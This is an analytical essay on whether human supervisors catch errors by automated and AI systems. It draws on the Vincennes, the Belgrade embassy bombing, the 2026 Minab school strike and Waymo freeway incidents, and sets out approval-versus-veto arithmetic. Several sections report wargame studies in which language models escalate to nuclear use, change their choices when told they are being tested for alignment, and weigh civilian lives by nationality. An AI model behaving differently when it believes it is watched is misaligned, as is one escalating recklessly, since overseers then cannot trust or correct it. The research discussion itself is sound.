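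A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, commanded by Commander David Carlson, was in the same dangerous waters and watching the same airliner. According to the Iran Chamber Society's account, the Sides identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, but that judgement did not reach Rogers in time. One comparison can't prove much, and the Sides was not in a gunfight. Still, it suggests that general knowledge of the danger did not make the misreading inevitable, and that a crew away from the fight might have corrected it if the two ships had shared their assessments.

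### An embassy at the wrong address

During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over its actions in Kosovo, American planners wanted to hit the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that traded in arms. The people who selected the target chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and had weeks to find the error. On the night of 7 May, a B-2 bomber hit the embassy, about 300 metres from the agency, and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July.

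The CIA had nominated the target, its only nomination in the campaign. Its officers had the street address of the target agency's headquarters, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. They consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the building. An officer therefore estimated its position from how house numbers ran along nearby streets, using a technique soldiers learn for navigating across country. Tenet called the method severely flawed.

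Military staff then checked the target against databases of embassies and other places to avoid, but these still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Satellite photographs showed no flag or seal that might have identified the building as an embassy. Several offices reviewed the target, and none caught the error.

Extra reviewers add less protection when they rely on the same source. If three reviewers use independent records that each misplace one embassy in a hundred, all three will have the wrong location for a given embassy about one time in a million. If the records are all copies of one original, the figure is one in a hundred, the same as for a single reviewer.

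One intelligence officer suspected that the coordinates were wrong and told working-level colleagues, including military staff in Europe, but the warning never reached anyone senior enough to take the building off the target list. The officer did not know that the building was an embassy, so the warning was only about a possible mistake in an arms agency's address, which sounds far less urgent than a possible strike on Chinese diplomats.

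American diplomats had visited the embassy at its new address, but the review did not include them. Nobody who did take part needed a lecture on what bombing a Chinese embassy would do to relations with Beijing. They had all the political understanding that the context argument asks of a supervisor, and what they lacked was an address. (The Chinese government never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. If it was deliberate, the case has no bearing on whether reviewers catch errors.)

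### A school in an old database

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during classes on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of the base.

Counts of the dead differ. The local prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In the second week of March,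 *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175.

The building had looked like a school for years. According to Just Security, it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances were opened. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a lively website. A satellite image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard.

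An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The analyst recorded the finding in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, so it never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

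Commanders did receive a different warning. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, reports that both databases clearly marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, and analysts gave priority to missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. Many lesser targets kept old data, some of it ten years out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency". According to the Turkish news site Harici, a senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list, so a person was in the loop.

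The analyst's 2019 note and the general warning are easy to confuse. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and demanded to know why the Pentagon had "ignored" the analyst's concerns. If the Los Angeles Times is right, commanders could not have ignored the note, because they never saw it. They did see the general warning, but it covered only the age of the data. That label was a good reason to check the records, but an officer facing hundreds of records with the same label could not tell from it which one was a school.

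It is still unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting that tests the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did review targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether that included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A reviewer might have missed the school anyway. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

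### Investigators, Palantir and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The public knows about them mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from such officials, who blamed outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure.

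The AI is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps staff assemble and review targets quickly. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so at Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. A written list of who checks what would have exposed this dangerous gap before the war.

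Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. Both can be true, because a commander can approve a target that software has recommended. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, a person was in the loop, but that person may still have had no way of knowing about the school.

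Central Command's own effort to learn from the strike was slow. The American military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and in the last stage analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered this last stage for Minab, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped officers still launching strikes. An American official replied that a separate, independent investigation had replaced the usual review. The official said its findings were submitted in April but needed further work because the failures went back years.

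In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It judged that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that leaving the database out of date was worse than simple negligence. The State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible. In October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were holding back an almost finished Pentagon report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon report's conclusions reportedly matched officials' earlier statements about old imagery, flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI.

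Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information, which could reveal a school's website. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an error it flags may return the next time someone uses the same record unless a person also corrects the entry.

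### Tracing a fact to the supervisor

The same weaknesses can appear outside war. A hospital pharmacist may approve doses that a program proposes without seeing that a clinic across town has recorded the patient's allergy. Anyone who sets up or inspects such an arrangement should pick a few facts that would make an action wrong and check whether each one would reach the supervisor.

| Question | How to check | Bad sign |
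|---|---|---|
| Who knows the fact? | Name the person or office that would learn it first | The people who know it have no part in the review |
| How does it reach the supervisor? | Enter a correction where that person would enter it, and time its arrival | It stops in a system that the supervisor never opens |
| How old is it? | Find the date when someone last compared the record with the world | The screen shows only when someone last edited the file |
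| Would expectation distort it? | Compare what staff report aloud with what the instruments recorded | Staff pass on a conclusion such as "fighter" without the altitude and speed |

Small rates of change add up when records are old. Suppose that 1% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year. After seven years, the age of the imagery reportedly used for Minab, a given building has about a 93% chance (0.99^7) of still having its old use, so about 68 entries in a list of 1,000 would be wrong. Few of those would be schools, but a supervisor who looks only at the list can't tell which. Checking every building once a year would keep the number of wrong entries to ten or fewer.

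Whoever does the tracing should also find out where each reviewer gets information. A second reviewer who opens the same database is mainly checking for typing errors, while one who telephones a diplomat or looks at a recent photograph can find out that the database is wrong. Reviewers should also be able to report unproven doubts to someone who can pause the action, because the officer who doubted the Belgrade coordinates could not have proved they were wrong.

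Expectation is the hardest of the four to test, because the people affected don't notice it. Vincennes suggests showing the supervisor the raw reading beside the crew's interpretation as a precaution. A captain may not look at either during a gunfight, but one who sees "12,000 feet and rising" next to "descending" has a chance to ask which is right.

### Whether the organisation is to blame

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these cases show bad organisation and don't discredit human judgement. A commander who knew that the building in Minab was a school would presumably have refused to hit it, and the planners of the Belgrade strike would certainly have spared the embassy if they had known what it was. On this view, people need better information, and replacing them with machines would solve nothing.

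The history of the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme supports the reply, because the military largely dismantled a system that might have brought the right fact to a commander. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a strategy launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing risks more closely before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. The team that did this work at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, by Erfan's account, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

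Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing practice, and he thought checking the results afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. This fits Belgrade, where no AI was involved and every review missed a false assumption about an address.

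The reply works less well as a defence of the context argument. Scharre's sniper team could see the girl with the goats, but most supervisors of automated systems see only what their organisation shows them. If a targeting program and the officer who approves its output both depend on the same stale database, even a wise officer lacks the information needed to catch its errors. The claim that people would notice context if they were properly informed therefore doesn't describe the arrangement in use.

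Human judgement was also partly to blame. The Vincennes had correct data on board, but members of its crew misread or misreported some of it. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that their information was old and chose to go ahead under pressure from above. That pressure makes it partly an organisational failure, but people are in the loop to make judgements such as whether to wait for better information.

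Fixing the organisation also weakens the case for relying on a person to supply the missing fact. If the 2019 note had been linked to the target database, the approving officer would have learned that the building was a school. Maven would have had the same information, and a simple rule could then have kept the school off the list before any officer saw it.

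## Whether the machine lacks that context

The context argument took shape when autonomous systems were narrow. A radar measures an aircraft's position and speed, a missile-defence computer calculates whether two paths will cross, and a route planner finds the quickest road. None of them can account for a ceasefire under negotiation, because their inputs cannot represent one. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including histories, treaties and newspapers, and can explain why boarding a Chinese ship might cause a crisis. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that the system lacks the facts that make an action wrong.

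### A robotaxi at a traffic break

Many current systems still miss things that most people would grasp. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris, a routine manoeuvre called a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo taxi came up to the stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo or its remote staff, so an officer swerved into the gap to block the taxi, which then moved back into line.

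A day earlier, three Waymo taxis had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the traffic break had also contributed to the order.

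Waymo had already tried to fix the construction problem. It suspended freeway service in May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in which cars entered closed zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* It told the federal regulator that cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them. The taxis returned to freeways in late July and early August with software that included "advanced scene recognition" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*), but they were in a closed zone again about three months later.

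None of this makes the cars bad drivers on average. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But traffic breaks and closed ramps are rare in millions of miles of ordinary driving, so a crash average barely reflects how a car handles them.

Public accounts don't explain why the taxi tried to pass the police. The software may not have identified the patrol cars as police, or it may have identified them and still treated them as slow vehicles it had room to pass, and these faults need different repairs.

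### Four kinds of gap

At least four faults can lead a system to take an action that is wrong in its context. The table illustrates them with an imaginary program that advises a navy on which cargo ships to board.

| Gap | What goes wrong | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The program doesn't know that talks with the ship's home government open tomorrow | Access to the diplomatic calendar |
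| Wrong objective | It has the calendar, but its designers score it only on the contraband it finds | A different objective |
| Poor weighing | Its instructions tell it to avoid diplomatic harm, but it treats the talks as a minor detail | A model that weighs such facts better |
| Lack of authority | It correctly predicts that boarding could wreck the talks, but nobody has given it the right to decide whether the cargo is worth that | A decision by someone with the mandate |

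An inspector can often tell the gaps apart by replaying a bad decision with the missing fact supplied. If the program no longer takes the action, it lacked information. If it still does, the inspector should check the goal its designers set, and then how it weighs the facts.

The traffic break could have involved any of the first three. In any case, the taxi lacked the authority to overrule the officers holding the traffic, even if its sensors had correctly shown a clear and safe lane.

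### Language models in war games

Researchers have used simulated crises to test how language models handle political context. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five off-the-shelf models play the governments of eight invented nations. All five escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Their stated reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. No people played, so the experiment can't show whether officials would have been more careful under the same rules.

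Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models respond to the same crisis in separate simulations. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted significantly when the scenario changed. The models were also poor at imitating a group of people. The players they simulated agreed with one another far too readily, and describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions.

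Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer experiment at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have also replaced. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

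At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum.

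GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline it mostly held back, and it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges.

The rules help explain the lack of concessions. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. None of the victory conditions counted civilian deaths. A model that offered a concession would therefore generally lose territory at once, and a human player who wanted to win might also have refused to concede. Payne's results are striking evidence of what these models will do when a game rewards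 escalation, but weaker evidence that they would give the same advice to a government that wanted to avoid a war.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a much calmer result at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute through several turns of a military crisis without going to war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. This surprised League and Dawson, who had read the earlier studies. They then raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They admit in their subtitle that they don't know where the escalation in such games comes from.

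A game can show whether a model brings up a political fact unprompted, how well it predicts an opponent and how easily a change of wording alters its choice. It can't show directly whether the model has good judgement, because nobody knows the right move in an invented crisis. Nobody dies in a game, which may make both human players and models less restrained. Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the restraint of real leaders since 1945, but it is fairer to compare people and models playing the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. The way a game is run can also affect its outcome. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

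### The same facts, a different decision

Later experiments with simpler designs give clearer evidence of poor weighing, because they hold the facts fixed. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha on the last move of a crisis. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win the game immediately with no risk of retaliation. In the most telling version, Alpha was already certain to win without launching. Touchent never mentioned civilians or ethics in the instructions, and told the models that their leaders expected them to win.

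In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of its runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Four other models (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in at least 87% of runs in every language tested.

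All these models were surely trained on text saying that nuclear weapons kill civilians, so missing information can't explain the difference. That knowledge entered some decisions and not others. In 13 of the 30 English runs without the added instruction, Claude Sonnet's reasoning contained moral words such as "civilians". Only one of those 13 runs ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent can't establish that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. The prompt also framed the decision as a move in an academic game, which may have made a launch seem harmless.

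In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found a similar instability in 20 models, most of them newer than Payne's. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set each of five facts to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

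With the extra sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to about 7, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mostly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, rather than because they all gave more weight to civilians. A model whose priorities depend on whether somebody has mentioned a test is much harder for a supervisor to trust than one that always gives civilian deaths the most weight.

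A model can also take a fact into account in a way its owners would reject. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test published on his blog, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. The samples are small and the set-up is artificial, but nationality clearly affected Sonnet's decisions. Few governments would knowingly adopt a policy of ranking lives this way, and an officer who saw only one recommendation at a time would have trouble detecting it.

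Wording can change people's choices too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups to choose between the same two responses to an epidemic, one with a guaranteed outcome and the other a gamble. In the group that read about lives saved, 72% chose the guaranteed outcome. In the group that read about deaths, 78% chose the gamble. So these results don't establish that a human supervisor would weigh a political fact better than a model, though they do undermine the idea that a model will use a fact properly just because it has read about it.

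### What data and better models can fix

Missing information is the easiest gap to narrow if someone has recorded it. A road agency knows about a planned closure days in advance and could notify every car. California has begun to build a system for sending such information in emergencies. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials send a manufacturer an electronic boundary, which its cars must leave or avoid within two minutes. This would help with a large fire or a parade, but less with a sudden traffic break, since a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than two miles in two minutes.

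Giving the machine wider access can't supply facts that only a few people know. If two foreign ministers agree on a ceasefire by telephone and tell nobody for an hour, a targeting program won't have that information, and neither will the officer supervising it. Governments also have good reasons to keep details of secret negotiations out of systems that thousands of staff can search. A human supervisor has an advantage here only if someone trusts them with the secret, so anyone relying on that advantage should check that the person on duty would be told.

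A more capable model doesn't correct a wrong objective, and may pursue it more effectively. In Payne's game, for example, a better player would find better ways to gain territory. Designers can easily change the objective if they know what they left out, but the context argument is mostly about situations that nobody foresaw. For those, the best they can do is give the system a broad instruction, such as to avoid serious diplomatic harm, and rely on it to recognise such harm in an unfamiliar form. How well the system weighs that harm against its other goals then matters a great deal.

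Models may well get better at weighing, since it relies on skills that have improved quickly, such as predicting how people will react. The models Payne tested were already fairly good at such predictions. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000. But understanding a risk did not reliably lead to caution. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Chupilkin's panel included models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a single sentence still shifted the responses of all of them. General progress had not removed the problem by the summer of 2026, although deliberate training for consistency might.

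### Who has the right to decide

Suppose all three of those gaps closed, so that a program knows everything the navy knows about a suspicious cargo ship, has a sensible objective and weighs evidence better than any admiral. It correctly estimates that boarding the ship has a 60% chance of stopping a weapons shipment and a 5% chance of starting a fight with China. Whether to risk the fight for a chance to stop the shipment is still a political question. The answer depends on what risks a country is willing to take, and in most countries the people entitled to decide are those the public can question and remove.

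Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, argued in a 2025 piece for the Arms Control Association that machines cannot replicate human contextual understanding, common sense or moral judgement, and that the decision to launch nuclear weapons must remain a human responsibility. The first claim is a prediction, and he also expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security tasks. The second would still hold even if the prediction proved wrong. Governments seem to agree with the second claim, at least in public. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a new test of how models answer nuclear policy questions, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

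A government can hand over authority to a machine, and already does so in a limited way when it lets a warship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. The gap therefore closes when a government decides to delegate, not when a model reaches some level of skill, though skill affects whether delegating is wise. A minister might reasonably let software decide which missiles to shoot down and still refuse to let the same software decide whether to board a Chinese ship.

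A human supervisor, such as a sergeant watching a screen, has no more right than the program to decide that an action is worth a crisis with Beijing. If the action raises a political question, the sergeant's job is to stop it and pass the question up to someone with the authority to answer it. Good software could do that too. If a model recognised a question as political and referred it to a minister, the minister would only have to decide. Human approval would still be necessary, but because the minister has the mandate to decide rather than because people are better at noticing context.

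Advice from models can blur this division. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that human strategists already get advice from models, which shapes their discussions. A leader who sees only the options a model has ranked keeps the formal right to decide, but many of the political choices have been made by the model.

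### The machine as a check on the person

A machine can also look for context that a tired or misinformed person has missed. After the strike on the school in Minab, some targeting experts suggested that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder. This could help because a public map draws on different sources from a military database, so it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

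Suppose such a check is run on a list of 1,000 targets, five of which are buildings that have become schools or clinics, and the software flags 80% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 54 alerts, of which four would be real, and it would miss one building. At ten minutes an alert, one analyst could review them all in about nine hours. That is little time to spend on finding four buildings full of civilians, but commanders who were already in a hurry at Minab might have been tempted to skip the review. An analyst might also start dismissing alerts without looking properly after a dozen false alarms.

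An enemy could also exploit the check by marking a barracks as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a fresh look at the building rather than automatic removal from the list.

Nobody has published a test of how many errors a map check would catch on a real target list, but there is good evidence that machines can serve as a check when the context is physical. The American F-16 has a system that compares its flight path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, for example after the pilot blacks out. The U.S. Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. But the ground is easy to define and rarely changes, and pilots almost never intend to hit it. The meaning of a crowd outside a building, or of a ship's flag during a trade dispute, is much harder to put into a database.

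Language models could in principle extend such checks to social facts. A model that monitored the news overnight could tell an officer at 4 a.m. that a ceasefire had begun an hour earlier. But having a language model in the system isn't enough. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the Maven software, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. No public account shows what part, if any, Claude played in the choice of the school. A model may be able to find a school's website, but it will do so only if someone gives it internet access and asks it to look.

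Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI may worsen a crisis by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Their concern applies particularly to a system that both recommends actions and checks them, since a model that has misread a situation is likely to misread it again. A separate checker that has its own sources, and can flag a possible error but can't propose a target, avoids some of that danger. It also leaves the officer with a manageable question, such as whether a particular building is a school.

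## Choosing approval or veto, and how many decisions one person can take

A supervisor may know that talks with a ship's home government open tomorrow but be unable to use that knowledge, because the system has already acted or because two hundred other decisions are waiting. Designers largely determine in advance whether this happens, by choosing between approval and veto and by setting how many decisions one person receives.

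### When nobody answers

Approval and veto lead to the same result if the supervisor judges an action correctly and in time. The results differ when the supervisor doesn't respond, perhaps because they are asleep, busy or still reading. A system that needs approval then doesn't take the action, even if it was right, while a system that acts unless vetoed goes ahead, even if the action is wrong and does harm.

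Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *W* the cost of carrying out a wrong action, *D* the cost of losing a right one, and *r* the chance that the person judges correctly in time. The supervisor's failures then cost, on average for each proposed action:

- under approval, (1 − r)(1 − p)D
- under veto, (1 − r)pW

Both lines contain (1 − r), so it cancels, and approval is better when pW is greater than (1 − p)D.

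Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one action in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001) and that the supervisor judges correctly in time in 80% of cases (r = 0.8).

| Cost of a wrong action | Failures under approval | Failures under veto | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 5,000D | 0.2 × 0.999 × D ≈ 0.2D | 0.2 × 0.001 × 5,000D = 1D | Approval |
| W = 100D | 0.2 × 0.999 × D ≈ 0.2D | 0.2 × 0.001 × 100D = 0.02D | Veto |

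Only the stakes differ between the two rows; the machine and the person each perform equally well in both. The higher ratio might suit a navy deciding whether to board foreign ships, because a wrong boarding could start a crisis, while a missed one lets a smuggler through. The lower ratio might suit a city that uses software to retime its traffic lights.

Because r drops out, a designer can apply the rule by judging whether the machine would do more good than harm without a supervisor. If it would, it can act subject to a veto. Otherwise, it should wait for approval.

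Nobody is likely to know p precisely for political errors, but applying the rule only requires knowing whether p is above or below a threshold. At W = 5,000D, approval is better unless fewer than about one action in 5,000 is wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below that threshold would require about 15,000 consecutive error-free actions, under conditions like those in actual use. At W = 100D, the threshold is about one in a hundred, and a few hundred consecutive error-free actions would be enough.

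### When the person is better at one role

The calculation assumes that every failure is a failure to respond. But an approver can also fail by approving a wrong action without reading it, which does the same harm as failing to veto it. In the 5,000D case, if half of the approver's failures are unread approvals, the expected loss under approval rises from 0.2D to 0.6D. If all of them are, it reaches 1D and approval has no advantage over veto.

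The same person may be more reliable in one role than in the other. Approval is then better when (1 − r_approval)(1 − p)D is less than (1 − r_veto)pW. At W = 5,000D, a watcher has to be right in time about 96% of the time to match an approver who is right 80% of the time. At W = 100D, an approver has to reach 98% to match a watcher at 80%. An approver at 80% would do worse there than no supervisor at all, because the expected loss from an unsupervised machine is only pW, or 0.1D, per action.

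It isn't obvious which role makes people more reliable. Approval puts every action in front of a person, so each one has at least a chance of being reviewed before it happens. But it uses up that person's attention on one routine case after another. A watcher with a veto doesn't have to answer each case and may notice patterns across them, such as that the last four boardings this morning all involved ships from the same country. But the watcher has to notice the problem and object before the time for a veto runs out.

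*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports an experiment in which twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences, using one of four displays. With three of the displays, the drones armed and fired only on the operator's command, and one of these displays also recommended changes to the schedule. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

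In the busier of two half-hour sessions, people who received recommendations took significantly longer to notice that a drone needed them than people with the veto display did. They had fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the mission. This fits the idea that a watcher keeps a wider view, but only three people used each display. The recommendations may also have hurt performance more than the command role did. A group with the same timeline but no recommendations had shorter queues of waiting drones, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

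Supervisors with a veto have their own reasons not to use it. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that the better a weapon's record, the more people will hesitate to override it. They also want to hold people responsible for unjustified overrides, though not for ones that were reasonable at the time. That distinction may be hard to rely on under pressure. A supervisor who expects an inquiry after stopping a good strike, but none after allowing a bad one, has a reason to let strikes proceed.

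### How long a veto window has to be

A veto window must be long enough for a person to see the alert, find the relevant facts, decide and press the button. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes proposals for autonomous weapons that range from "sufficient time for deliberation" to the ability to intervene "at any point in time", but neither phrase specifies how many seconds a designer should allow.

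The designer can find out how long people need by timing them on difficult cases. If they settle nine in ten of those cases within four minutes, a four-minute window is still too short for the tenth, which may well be the one with an unfamiliar political problem. The average time across all cases is a bad guide because easy cases dominate it.

Windows also overlap. If a system announces a new action every ten seconds and allows thirty seconds to veto each, three windows are always open and the supervisor has an average of ten seconds per action. Lengthening the window to five minutes gives the supervisor more time to catch up after one hard case, but the average stays at ten seconds unless the system announces fewer actions or more supervisors share them.

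### Why missile defences act first

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 states that had or were developing defences that select and fire at incoming targets while a crew supervises. These defences include ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot systems, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and devices that protect armoured vehicles. The crew supervises by veto because an attack may leave no time to approve each shot.

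A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship, flying at about the speed of sound, arrives in about a minute. If six arrive together, a single approver has ten seconds for each, and less in practice because the defence has to fire well before impact. Approval would fail most of the time, and each failure could destroy the ship.

Comparing the harms supports the same conclusion. Even if shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as losing the ship (W = D), acting by default is better as long as a proposed shot is more likely right than wrong. That condition probably holds on the open ocean during an attack, but it may not hold near an airport such as Bandar Abbas. A captain therefore has to reconsider the mode whenever the ship moves or the traffic changes.

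Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement, but the crew can still shut the system down before the next one. This matters because Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft within two weeks of each other in 2003. The crews are also on site, so they can intervene through the hardware if the software fails. When the paper was written, these defences protected occupied bases and vehicles and fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than at people.

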